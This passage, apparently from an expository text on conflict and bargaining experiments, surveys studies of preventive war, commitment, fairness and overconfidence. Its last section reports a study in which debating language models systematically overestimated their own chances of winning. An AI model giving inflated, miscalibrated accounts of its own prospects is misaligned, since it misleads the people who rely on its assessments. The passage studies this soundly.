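In many repeated games, people cooperate more if they expect to meet again. Fearon's model of preventive war implies the opposite, because a side that is losing power has more to fear when the future is long. Tingley tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) with 72 students, half of whom played with a short expected future and half with a long one.

In each period of Tingley's game, A proposes a division of a resource worth 1, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, each loses 0.2, and the winner of a lottery keeps the whole resource for as long as the game lasts. A wins the lottery with probability 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 in every later one. After each period, the computer continues the game with probability δ, which was 0.3 in one treatment and 0.7 in the other. Students received $10 for turning up and $1 per point, and they earned an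 average of $17 when δ was 0.3 and $24 when it was 0.7.

When δ is 0.7, the left-hand side of Fearon's condition for an immediate attack is 0.49 − 0.30 = 0.19, which exceeds the right-hand side of 0.018, so B should refuse any first offer. When δ is 0.3, the left-hand side is negative, and A can keep the peace by offering 0.73.

Each student played every other student in the session once, and then they repeated the cycle. The length of the future made almost no difference in the first cycle, when B refused 54 percent of first offers with the long future and 55 percent with the short one. In the second cycle, the rates were 63 and 51 percent, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The effect was clearer for generous offers. In the second cycle, B refused 61 percent of offers of at least 0.7 with the long future and 35 percent with the short one.

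Low offers explain part of the fighting in the short-future treatment. Even in the second cycle, A's offers averaged 0.63, less than the 0.73 that B should have required.

McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, found a larger effect in a simpler game. They paired 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and gave each pair 100 points per round. Each student chose "split" or "flip" once, at the start. If both chose to split, each received 50 points in every round, minus a fee of 30 that represented the cost of staying armed. If either chose to flip, a coin toss decided who got everything. The winner received 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and received nothing after that.

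| Chance of another round | Average payoff from splitting | Average payoff from flipping | Students who chose to flip | Games that ended in a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

These students clearly responded to how long the game would last, but the experiment is a weak test of broken promises. The players could not bargain over shares, and in the longer games both expected to earn more from the coin toss than from the only settlement the rules allowed. That settlement resembles Powell's case of an armed peace that costs more than war. Both players would have earned even more by splitting the points and no longer paying the fee, but they had no way to agree on that.

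### Keeping the power shift and removing the commitment problem

Lengthening the game also makes the fee for fighting smaller relative to the prize. Tingley's game lasts 3.3 periods on average when δ is 0.7 and 1.4 periods when it is 0.3, so the fee of 0.2 is about 6 percent of the expected resource in the long game and 14 percent in the short one. Students may have refused more offers in the long game partly because the fee was relatively small. A was also free to exploit its later strength in both treatments, so neither shows what B would have done if A could have committed not to.

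Quek used a better comparison in *Rationalist Experiments on War*. His control group also faced a shift in power, but without the commitment problem. Adding the commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. If people fought simply because they dislike becoming weaker, both groups should have fought equally often.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, made a similar comparison in a two-stage game. In each stage, A, the rising side, offers a division of 10 tokens, and B accepts or fights. If B fights in either stage, the winner takes all 20 tokens, any earlier division is cancelled, and each side loses 5 tokens. B has an 80 percent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only a 30 percent chance in the second.

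B therefore expects 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens from fighting at once. In the second stage, it would expect only 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 token from fighting. If B has already received at least 1 token, it has no reason to fight then, and A can keep all of the second 10. The most A can credibly give B is the first 10 tokens, which is less than 11, so B should fight at once. A also announces a plan for the second stage, but in the basic version of the game it can ignore the plan.

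When the computer carried out A's plan automatically, A could prevent a fight by promising B a total of 11. In theory, the rate of first-stage fights should have dropped from 100 percent to zero, but it actually dropped from 57 to 44 percent.

One reason for the small drop is that A often promised too little. In 42 percent of cases the total was below 11, and B fought in 60 percent of those. When A promised at least 11, B fought 32 percent of the time. (A total of exactly 11 only matches what B expects from fighting, so B loses nothing on average by refusing it.) Anyone who tests for a commitment problem by guaranteeing a deal therefore has to check that the deal was good enough, because B fighting despite a guaranteed 9 tokens is no evidence against a commitment problem.

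The ability to commit did not benefit A, the side that had it. A earned 3.7 tokens per round without a binding plan and 3.6 with one, while B's earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8.

### Where people depart from the predictions

Abbink and colleagues ran seven versions of the game with 470 students at Nanjing Audit University. In most versions, the computer formed new pairs for each of 20 rounds. The table shows the share of rounds in which B fought in the first stage.

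| Version | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 100% | 57% |
| Smaller shift: B's first-stage chance of winning is 70% | 0% | 41% |
| A's plan is binding | 0% | 44% |
| A and B chat for two minutes before each round | 100% | 29% |
| The same pair plays all 20 rounds | 100% | 37% |
| Fighting costs each side 9 tokens | 0% | 27% |
| Fighting costs each side 1 token | 100% | 72% |

People fought less than theory predicted when fighting was the expected outcome, and more when peace was. The other experiments show the same pattern. About a third of McBride and Skaperdas's students chose to split when flipping paid more, and about a quarter chose to flip when splitting paid more.

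Part of the explanation is that people respond gradually to what they stand to gain, whereas the theory predicts that they switch from peace to war as soon as fighting pays slightly more. This is clearest in the rounds where A offered the maximum of 10 tokens in the first stage.

| Version | B's average gain from fighting instead of taking 10 tokens | How often B fought |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting costs 9 | −3 | 8% |
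| Smaller shift | −1 | 25% |
| Basic game | +1 | 47% |
| Fighting costs 1 | +5 | 65% |

Even when fighting paid one token more on average, fewer than half fought. In the basic game, B gains 15 tokens in four out of five fights and loses 5 otherwise, so even a slightly risk-averse person may prefer a sure 10. Abbink and colleagues also point out that B may accept 10 because it is half of all the tokens and so seems fair.

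The excess fighting often began with a low offer. In the version with the smaller shift, A needed to offer at least 9 tokens in the first stage but did so only about half the time. Nearly two thirds of the first-stage fights followed lower offers, which B had good reason to refuse.

Commitment problems cannot explain some other fights. In the basic game and the version with the smaller shift, B fought in 11 to 12 percent of the rounds that reached the second stage. Fighting at that stage brought B 1 token on average, while A's offers over the two stages never totalled less than 3. B was giving up money to reject a poor division.

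### Talk and repeated meetings

When A's announced plan was not binding, it had no measurable effect on B's decision, as expected of cheap talk. But two minutes of free conversation, also non-binding, cut the rate of first-stage fights roughly in half.

Pairs who talked often agreed to divide the 20 tokens equally, with B receiving either 10 in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. Taking 5 in each stage required B to trust A, who could keep everything once B was weak. B refused a first offer of 5 tokens 66 percent of the time in the basic game, but only 31 percent of the time after a conversation. Abbink and colleagues doubt that faith in A's plan explains the effect, because the number A announced still made no difference. But a B who accepts 5 tokens when fighting is worth 11 must either expect more later or value agreement for its own sake.

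Playing repeatedly with the same partner also reduced fighting in Abbink and colleagues' experiment, whereas a longer future made conflict more likely in the other two. The results differ because Abbink's pairs restarted the game each round with the original balance of power, so the loser of one fight could reward or punish the winner in the next. In the other two experiments, a fight decided who held the prize until the game ended, and the loser could do nothing about it. This fits Fearon's argument that repeated dealings support promises only if the victim of a betrayal survives to respond.

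Playing repeated rounds could also prolong fighting. A pair that had fought in one round was 37 percentage points more likely to fight in the next, although some of this may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

### Promises that bind only sometimes

Commitment can also be a matter of degree. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) studied this in *The Political Coase Theorem* with 160 students in Argentina, using a game about taxation instead of war. A citizen chooses how hard to work, and a ruler can tax the proceeds. If the citizen expects the ruler to take everything, he works little, and both end up worse off than under a moderate tax.

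In three of the four treatments, the ruler's promises were binding with probability 0, 0.25 or 0.75. In the fourth, only the citizen could make binding promises, so the ruler had to give up power before the two could benefit from them. Better opportunities to commit increased the pair's combined earnings on average, even when they required the ruler to give up power, but only large improvements had a significant effect. People cooperated more than the theory predicted when commitment was weak and less when it was strong.

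Abbink and colleagues describe two earlier experiments on agreements that nobody enforced. In a 2013 study by Kimbrough and Sheremeta, side payments reduced conflict only if they were binding. In a 2015 study by Kimbrough and others, tossing a coin to settle a dispute could reduce conflict even though the loser was free to reject the result and fight. Some people apparently accept losing a fair toss, unlike the loser in Powell's argument.

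### What hidden information added

Quek varied private information in the same design and found that it made no significant difference to the rate of conflict when power was shifting. One possible reason is that a severe commitment problem leads to conflict whether or not players have private information.

In the earlier two-period example, B's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.1. Suppose A does not know B's cost of fighting, which is between 0 and 0.2. Whatever its cost, B expects at least 1.2 from attacking at once. It cannot count on more than 1.1 from waiting, even if A gives up the whole first unit. B therefore attacks whatever its cost, so it makes no difference whether A knows that cost.

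If A can bind itself to give B part of the second unit but does not know B's cost of fighting, it may gamble on a promise that is too small to prevent a fight if B's cost is low. Hidden information can then cause a fight, whereas without a binding promise the commitment problem made one certain whatever A knew.

Quek's result is therefore good evidence that people can fight without private information, and that revealing it may not stop them if promises still can't be enforced. It isn't evidence that private information is harmless when power is stable or when someone can enforce the deal. A statistically insignificant result is also compatible with a small effect, especially if conflict is already so common that it can hardly increase. An experimenter who suspects both causes should test the effect of private information again with the deal guaranteed.

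### Students, small stakes and neutral words

The incentives in these experiments were sometimes tiny. In Abbink and colleagues' basic game, B gained only one token, worth about three US cents, by fighting instead of accepting the best credible offer. Participants in the three main versions earned about $10 on average for an hour's play, most of which did not depend on any single choice. Behaviour came closer to the predictions when the difference in payoff between fighting and accepting was larger, so some departures from theory may reflect indifference to a few cents.

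The participants were also students rather than people who decide on wars. Tingley expects experienced decision-makers to come closer to the theory, since his students did so with practice. He also sees no reason why a longer future would affect leaders in the opposite direction from students. A game theory class gave him some indirect support, as students who played after a lecture on repeated games made higher offers than those who played before it. They also seemed to refuse more often, but that difference could have been due to chance.

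Abbink and colleagues called the two sides Person A and Person B and labelled their choices "accept" and "reject". McBride and Skaperdas used "split" and "flip". Neutral wording keeps people's opinions about war from influencing their choices, but it also turns fighting into an ordinary gamble, with no deaths and no public to judge the decision. The rates of conflict are therefore little guide to how often states would fight in similar circumstances. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over, for example that people fought less when fighting cost more.

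## Why people fail to agree when nothing is hidden

The bargaining model can't explain some of the fights in these experiments. Abbink and colleagues' players often fought even when A's plan was binding and theory predicted peace. People also fail to agree in much simpler bargaining, where they can divide a prize however they like, any agreement is binding, and each knows everything that should matter according to the theory.

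### Bargaining over lottery tickets

To claim that two bargainers have complete information, an experimenter has to know how much each outcome is worth to them. Money is an imperfect measure, since a cautious person may prefer a sure $5 to an even chance of $12. In the late 1970s, the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues avoided this problem by having people bargain over 100 lottery tickets. A player who gets 40 tickets has a 40 percent chance of winning a cash prize, and the two players' prizes may differ. If they don't agree on a division before time runs out, both get nothing.

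Each player wins either their prize or nothing, so attitudes to risk make no difference and more tickets are always better. Both players therefore know each other's payoffs, even if neither knows how large the other's prize is. Standard theories predict that they will split the tickets equally and that learning the size of the prizes will not change the split.

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe the first test, which they ran in 1979. Players typed messages and offers to anonymous partners to divide lottery tickets, and each player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning their own prize. In one game, the prize was $1.25 for player 1 and $3.75 for player 2. Eight pairs who knew only their own prizes split the tickets almost equally. In 11 other pairs, who knew both prizes, player 1's share averaged 35 percentage points more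 than player 2's. A gap of 50 points would have given both players the same expected winnings, about $0.94 each. The average combines two clusters, because agreements tended towards either equal chances or equal expected winnings, according to Roth (1986) in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*.

Knowing the prizes might matter only because it gives players more to argue with. To test this, Roth, Malouf and Keith Murnighan ran a version in 1981 with prizes stated in chips. Some players knew how many chips the other could win but not what the chips were worth in cash. They could make the same arguments about chips that earlier players had made about money, yet they split the tickets about equally. Roth concludes that the effect is partly social and depends on which demands both players find credible.

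### Whose knowledge matters

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, separately tested the effects of what each player knew. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, so each would win $4 on average if the first got 20 lottery tickets and the second got 80. In some pairs neither player knew both prizes, in some only one did, and in others both did. In half the pairs, the players also knew which of them had this information.

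Agreements clustered around 20 and 80 only when the $5 player knew both prizes. Disagreement was most common, at 33 percent, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player knew only one, and neither could be sure what the other knew. In that case, the $20 player might honestly doubt that the other player's prize was only $5, and the $5 player could not tell whether the doubt was a ploy.

Something was hidden in that case, although it did not affect the payoffs as the theory defines them. But people also failed to agree when both players knew everything. In his lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, Crawford (2013) reports disagreement rates of 8 to 33 percent across the three experiments. He notes that disagreement was also especially common when both players knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness.

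Like A in Fearon's model, the $5 players who held out were accepting a higher risk of breakdown in return for a better deal. When they knew both prizes and neither player was sure what the other knew, they got better terms but reached fewer agreements, so their average number of tickets stayed about the same. (Getting 50 tickets in 90 percent of encounters and 67 tickets in 67 percent both average about 45.)

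### Two standards of fairness

Both standards are easy to defend, but each favours a different player. Suppose each player either insists on their preferred standard or accepts the other one, and both decide at the last moment. The $20 player then asks for 50 tickets or 20, and the $5 player asks for 80 or 50. If both insist, neither gets anything. Otherwise, each gets what they asked for.

If the $5 player insists 60 percent of the time, the $20 player averages 20 tickets whether or not they insist. If the $20 player insists 37.5 percent of the time, the $5 player averages 50 tickets whether or not they insist. At these rates, neither can gain by changing strategy, and both insist, and so fail to agree, in 0.6 × 0.375 = 22.5 percent of encounters. Rational players with complete information could therefore miss a deal this often through miscoordination alone.

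Roth proposed a theory of this kind in 1985. According to Crawford, its predictions came close to the disagreement rates in the early experiments, but a larger experiment in 1988 showed that it could not fully explain how the rates varied.

In this theory, players don't need to care about fairness, because a standard matters only as a guide to what the other player will accept. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a player who has won 80 percent of the money in many earlier games, without knowing that every opponent was working for the experimenter. The next opponent knows this record and will find it risky to ask for more than 20 percent. In the paper's experiment, bargainers with different expectations did get different payoffs.

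Conflicting standards don't always lead to disagreement. In 1975, Nydegger and Owen had 30 pairs bargain face to face, and all reached a deal. Ten pairs divided 60 chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. All ten gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so both received 40 cents. Roth and Malouf suggest that their own results may have varied more because their players were anonymous.

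### Waiting for the deadline

In 1988, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker described another pattern, the deadline effect, in which most agreements came just before time ran out. The same thing happens outside the laboratory. In one sample of lawsuits, 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day itself.

If waiting does no harm until the deadline, a player who concedes early loses the chance that the other will concede first. Both then have a reason to wait until the last moment to concede, and if they misjudge the timing, they get nothing.

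*Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* provides some evidence for this explanation. Players made very similar first offers and concessions whether they had more time or less, but they failed to agree more often when time was short. The effect was stronger for pairs whose first offers conflicted more. Since the time limit barely changed what players asked for, they probably failed to agree because they had too little time to close the gap.

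*Optimism, deadline effect, and stochastic deadlines* attributes delays in reaching agreement to players' optimism about their own bargaining power. In its model, the deadline effect disappears if the deadline is random and the players can make offers often enough.

### Refusing free money

In the ultimatum game, players cannot hold out for a better deal or make conflicting demands. A proposer offers a way to divide some money, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but many people refuse low ones.

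Practice does not eliminate these refusals. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) found that players were still losing a significant amount of money in late rounds, but that these losses almost disappeared when responders could commit in advance to rejecting certain proposals. Such responders are in the same position as the proposer in an ordinary ultimatum game, yet these responders demanded less than proposers usually do.

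The players used their extra power to ask for less than they could have, which would be strange if they simply wanted to hurt their partners. Chlass and Miettinen find the results consistent with reciprocity and with a concern for giving both players an equal opportunity.

### Fights at every balance of power

Another experiment, with 144 students at the University of Virginia, added a fight to the bargaining. A proposer demanded part of $10. The responder could accept or make a counteroffer, which could divide only $9. If the proposer refused the counteroffer, each player lost $2 and a lottery decided who got the $9. Both knew the proposer's chance of winning, which was 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent.

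With an 80 percent chance of winning, the proposer expects 0.8 × $9 − $2 = $5.20 from a fight and should accept a counteroffer of $6, which leaves $3 for the responder. The proposer can therefore demand $7 at the start, which leaves the responder the same $3. By the same reasoning, the first demand should be $1, $3 or $5 at the lower chances of winning. In theory, the two sides never fight, whatever the balance of power.

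The students fought in about a quarter of encounters, whether or not their chances of winning were similar. Proposers demanded more when they were more likely to win, but the increase was smaller than predicted.

The experimenters showed that ordinary mistakes could produce about this much fighting. In their model, people choose the worse option more often when it is only slightly worse. With the error rate they estimated, a proposer choosing between $6 and a fight worth $5.20 would fight about 29 percent of the time. An offer of $7 would lower that to 12 percent.

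The model predicts the overall rate of fighting about right without assuming any concern for fairness. But any model in which players make mistakes predicts some fights, and the experimenters estimated the size of the mistakes from the same data, so the fit is weak evidence that mistakes caused the fighting. The model also did not predict a rise in fighting in later rounds when the proposer had an 80 percent chance of winning.

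The balance of power may sometimes affect whether people fight. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) found that players who chose their own demands were more likely to fight when their strengths were more unequal. When a mediator proposed the division instead, the balance of power made no difference.

### The same facts, read differently

People also disagree because they judge the same facts in their own favour. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on this self-serving bias. In some, the researchers randomly assigned participants to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit and gave them extensive material to read.

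Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that self-serving bias causes bargaining to fail, and that it arises because people evaluate information selectively. They also found evidence of it in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Showing both sides more evidence may not help if each gives more weight to the evidence that favors it, but the researchers reduced the number of failures by correcting the bias.

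A biased responder need not cause a breakdown if the proposer anticipates the bias. In the model of *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, ultimatum bargaining breaks down because proposers don't understand the bias. This brings back a version of the information problem, because the proposer doesn't know what the responder will accept.

### Could the hidden cost be unfairness?

A defender of the rationalist account can object that players in all these experiments may still have private information, even when they know each other's cash payoffs. Each player may not know how much the other minds an unfair division, which the experimenter can't control.

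Suppose a proposer divides $10, and a responder counts every dollar by which the proposer gets more as a loss of a dollars. An offer of x leaves a gap of 10 − 2x, so the responder accepts only if x is at least a(10 − 2x), which means

x ≥ 10a / (1 + 2a).

A tolerant responder with a = 1/3 accepts $2, while a stricter one with a = 2 accepts nothing below $4. If four responders in five are tolerant, a proposer who cares only about money averages 0.8 × $8 = $6.40 by offering $2 and gets $6 by offering $4. The proposer therefore offers $2, and one responder in five refuses. This is Fearon's trade-off between risk and return. Here, the risk arises because the proposer doesn't know how much the responder dislikes unfairness.

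The lottery tickets don't remove this problem. They measure a player's payoff only if the player cares only about their own chance of winning. If the $5 player minds that the other expects to win more money, learning about the $20 prize changes the $5 player's payoffs by making an equal split of the tickets less attractive.

This reply could explain any result if the only evidence of a person's taste for fairness is that they refused an offer. Researchers need to measure the taste separately and then predict who will refuse. In 1985, Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker did something similar for attitudes to risk. They first had people choose between options such as a sure $5 and a gamble that paid $16 or $4, and then had cautious people bargain with bolder ones. The results supported the theory's predictions, but Roth reports that the effect was smaller than some of the effects of competing standards.

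Another approach is to vary what people know. In *Information in Ultimatum Games*, Croson compares rival models of what responders want. Responders insist on a minimum amount of money in one model and a minimum percentage of the total in another. Only the second kind of responder needs to know the total to judge an offer, so hiding it should affect the two kinds differently.

If hidden tastes cause refusals, then refusals should also stop once the proposer knows the lowest offer the responder will accept. Chlass and Miettinen's results fit this prediction, because a responder who commits in advance reveals which offers will fail. But the commitment also changes the responder's power, so the results don't show that the information was the cause.

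The reply is incomplete, because a fixed dislike of unfairness would not explain why correcting people's reading of the facts leads to more agreements. And if that dislike changes with the bargaining procedure, as reciprocity suggests it might, measuring it in one game may not help much in predicting how the same person will behave in another.

### When disclosure creates the dispute

Two sides can therefore fail to agree without being hostile, even when neither hides anything. They may apply different standards of fairness, read the same evidence differently, wait too long to concede or make mistakes. Someone who refuses an unfair offer at a loss to themselves does hurt the other side, but may have no wish to do so when treated fairly.

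Sharing information can also give people something new to argue about. In one of Roth and Murnighan's conditions, only the $20 player knew both prizes, and the $5 player knew this. The $20 players usually refused to reveal their prize. Many $5 players complained of unfair treatment, but Crawford reports that most of them settled for an equal split of the tickets. They could not demand equal winnings without knowing the other player's prize.

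*Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* reports a similar effect in an ultimatum game between a buyer and a seller. The gap between their shares averaged about 10 percentage points when both knew how much there was to divide and about 20 points when one did not. (The measure counts a rejected offer as a gap of zero, so these figures don't show how often disclosure led to a refusal.)

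Telling two AI agents each other's payoffs may likewise remove one cause of breakdown and introduce another. If the agents have picked up human ideas of fairness, they may respond to payoffs in dollars as Roth's players did. An experimenter could test whether the unit matters by stating the payoffs in arbitrary points instead.

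## Overconfidence in wargames and in language models

If people read evidence about a lawsuit in their own favour, they may do the same with evidence about who would win a fight. In the $100 example, no deal exists if both players are sure of winning, but smaller disagreements leave some room. If A puts its own chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, A wants at least p − cA and B wants at least r − cB. The prize covers both only if

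p + r − 1 ≤ cA + cB.

The left-hand side is the amount by which the sum of the two estimates exceeds one, and the right-hand side is the share of the prize that a fight would waste. A fight over the $100 wastes 0.4 of the prize, so a deal is possible unless the estimates add up to more than 1.4. If fighting cost each player only $2, two estimates of 53 percent would rule out every deal.

### When rational sides can disagree

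Fearon lists three reasons why two sides might expect different results from the same war. Leaders may be emotionally committed to a view, such as that their soldiers are braver than the enemy's. War is also complicated, so analysts with the same facts may disagree about what a new weapon will do. Finally, each side may know something the other does not.

For Fearon, only the last of these is fully rational, by Harsanyi's rule that the same information should lead to the same beliefs. The game theorist Robert Aumann drew out a consequence in 1976: rational agents cannot "agree to disagree". If they share a common prior, meaning the same beliefs before either learned anything in private, they cannot hold different estimates once both estimates are common knowledge. (Something is common knowledge when each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.)

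The historian Geoffrey Blainey made mutual optimism famous as an explanation of war. He traced the optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", so his theory explains war at least partly by error, though scholars often treat it as a rationalist one.

### Why the other side's willingness to fight is news

Private information can make both sides optimistic before a crisis, but it is less clear whether it can lead them to fight. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that it cannot, and illustrate the point with a dice game.

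Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins 1 from the lower, and each pays a fee of less than 1/6. If either declines, nothing happens. Suppose Alice rolls a 4 and thinks only about her own die. She wins against three of Bob's possible numbers and loses against two, so on average she gains 1/6 before the fee, and she agrees to play.

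But Bob reasons the same way and plays only with a 4 or more. Alice's 4 can at best tie against those numbers, so she should decline. Bob should decline with a 4 too, so anyone still willing to play has a 5 or a 6. A 5 can now only tie or lose, which leaves only players with a 6. They would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so nobody plays.

Fey and Ramsay prove the same result for a wide class of disputes. Consider all the circumstances in which the two sides would fight. For A to choose war, its average chance of winning across them must be at least its share of the available settlement plus its cost of fighting. The same is true of B. The two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares of the settlement, so adding the conditions together gives

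1 ≥ 1 + cA + cB,

which is impossible if war costs anything. The result even holds for some agents who are less than rational, such as those who ignore unwelcome news. It can fail if the two sides start from different beliefs that no private information explains.

### Who can stop the war?

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) reply that optimism does cause war in the standard crisis model, where one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose B holds 0.2 of a prize and wants more. B would win a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and war costs each side 0.1. A strong B therefore needs at least 0.7 of the prize to accept an offer, and a weak B needs at least 0.3.

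A does not know whether B is strong or weak. If A offers 0.7, it is sure of keeping 0.3. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 if B is weak, but a strong B fights, and the war is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to A. The low offer is better on average whenever A thinks B is less than two-thirds likely to be strong. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when it is confident enough to make the low offer, and B optimistic when it is strong, so war occurs exactly when both are optimistic.

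The result depends partly on that definition. Suppose A thinks B is 60 percent likely to be strong. A then puts its own chance of winning at 36 percent, and a strong B puts its own at 80 percent. These estimates add up to 1.16. The excess over one is less than the 0.2 that a war would waste, so both sides would prefer a deal giving B between 0.70 and 0.74 to war. A still makes the low offer because it hopes B is weak. This war results from the trade-off between risk and return, since the two sides' estimates left room for a deal. If A instead thought B only 25 percent likely to be strong, the estimates would add up to 1.3, and no division would satisfy both.

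Fey and Ramsay raise a different objection to such models. Once B refuses, A knows that B is strong and would rather offer 0.7 than fight, but the rules do not let it. With a "hot line", A would call and settle. Slantchev and Tarar have two answers:

- A refusal may leave A optimistic. Suppose B could be weak, moderate or strong, with a chance of winning of 25, 50 or 75 percent, and A thinks the moderate type has a probability of one-third and the strong type one-fifth. If B refuses the lowest offer, A's estimate that B is strong rises to only 37.5 percent. Given one more final offer, A would gamble again.
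- If A could always reopen talks after a refusal, it would never have to concede anything. B could not start a war without A's consent, so A would keep its 0.8 of the prize forever.

Fey and Ramsay's model and Slantchev and Tarar's differ on whether a side that prefers to settle can impose peace on one that prefers to fight. In Fey and Ramsay's model it can, because either side can choose a settlement whose terms do not depend on who asked for it. In Slantchev and Tarar's it cannot, because a side that finds the terms worse than war can attack. Slantchev and Tarar's assumption fits states better, since a state can invade another without its consent. Fey and Ramsay do not claim that their assumption holds in every crisis; they adopt it to isolate optimism from other causes. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011), they study models in which either side can start a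 war, and find that war can occur without mutual optimism and mutual optimism without war.

Software agents could face either set of rules. If a marketplace lets either agent send a dispute to an arbitrator whose ruling binds both, Fey and Ramsay's theorem applies, and optimism should lead two agents to fight only if at least one of them reasons badly or they started from different beliefs. Where agents make final offers, the same fight could be an ordinary gamble that requires neither bad reasoning nor different starting beliefs.

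### Wargames with people

Both arguments assume that each side learns from the other's behaviour as Alice and Bob do. Johnson and others published an experiment in 2006 on how people actually judge their chances. Players in a networked wargame acted as political leaders in a dispute. *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) reports that men overestimated their chances of success but women did not, and that more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

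The wargame provides some of the most direct evidence linking overconfidence to aggression, but the evidence is correlational. The experiment did not manipulate players' confidence, so a third trait, such as a taste for dominance, could have produced both the high estimates and the attacks. Players who already intended to attack may also have talked themselves into expecting success. Johnson and colleagues add that people may attack in a competitive game because they want to win it, regardless of what they would think appropriate in a real crisis.

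Their follow-up therefore had no opponent. In May 2007, 130 men at the University of California, Santa Barbara, most of them students, imagined being the US president in three crises: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. In each, they could make a concession, negotiate or use force. They then rated from 0 to 10 how likely their chosen policy was to succeed. Men who were more confident chose more aggressive policies, as did men who were more conservative.

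The crises were hypothetical and had no right answer, so nobody could say whether a rating of 8 was too high. Johnson and colleagues therefore call their measure confidence, and only assume that overconfidence is more common near the top of the scale. Because the men rated a policy they had already picked, the study cannot show whether confidence led them to choose force or choosing force made them confident. It also had no second player, so it cannot show whether two sides' estimates were incompatible.

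Overconfidence may start needless fights, but some evolutionary theorists suggest that it survived because it strengthens resolve and helps to bluff opponents. *Fortune Favours the Bold* uses a computer simulation to argue that overconfidence can bring advantages in war. The reasoning resembles the case for choosing a hawkish leader. Developers who kept the AI agents that won the most contests might select for overconfidence too.

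### Language models that expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten language models debated six policy motions. Each of the 60 debates paired two different models, which both gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model privately placed a bet from 0 to 100 as an estimate of its chance of winning.

After the opening speeches, the models' average confidence that they would win ranged from 65 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79 percent for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 67 percent and o3-mini 78 percent. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that reasoning models, larger models or models with better benchmark scores were less overconfident.

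They also had each model debate a copy of itself under three sets of instructions.

| Debate | Average estimate after opening | Average estimate after closing | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies, told that they are equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told that each has exactly a 50% chance | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
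| Two copies, each able to see the other's estimates | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

The estimates rose as the debates went on, and more evidence moved them further apart. In a common account of how wars end, by contrast, both sides learn the true odds by fighting until their estimates converge.

Private information could explain why both sides gave high estimates in a single debate, but it cannot explain these averages. When a model made its estimate, it had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, like a player who sees only their own die in a game where the higher roll wins. Counting a tie as half a win, a player who rolls a 5 correctly estimates their chance at 75 percent. If both players roll a 5, their estimates add up to 150 percent, though neither has made a mistake. But players with low rolls expect to lose, and across all rolls the average estimate is exactly 50 percent. In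 any contest with one winner, sound estimates must average 50 percent over both sides and many encounters, so an average of 73 or 83 percent is an error.

This argument does not depend on knowing who won, which Prasad and Nguyen could not establish reliably. Their AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes with themselves. The judges also favoured the side opposing the motion about 70 percent of the time, so 50 percent may have been the wrong estimate for either side alone, but the two sides' estimates should still have averaged 50 percent.

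The high estimates do not look like bluffs, since models that could see each other's estimates gave almost the same ones as models that could not. They may still reflect the role, because a model told to argue one side may continue as a confident advocate when asked for its odds, and it loses nothing real by betting too much. The models' private reasoning also sometimes implied a different number from the bet. College debaters in a 2007 study showed a similar bias, with an average estimate of 65 percent, but their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

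Instructions reduced the models' overconfidence. When Prasad and Nguyen asked models to consider why the opponent might win, their average estimate of their own chance of winning rose by only 3 points over the debate, from 67 to 70 percent. Telling models debating copies of themselves that their chance was exactly 50 percent worked best at the start. Their initial estimates averaged 50.0 percent, but ranged from 36 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for GPT-4o mini.

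The models had no settlement to accept or refuse, so the debates can't show whether their overconfidence would have made bargaining fail. If two agents carried these averages into the $100 example, the closing estimates would add up to 1.67 for different models and 1.50 for equally capable copies. Both totals exceed the limit of 1.4, so no deal would be possible. The copies' opening estimates would total 1.28, which leaves room for some deals. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge their chances better. Whether such estimates drive a model's choices, including in simulated nuclear crises, is a separate question.

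### Testing two copies with the same facts

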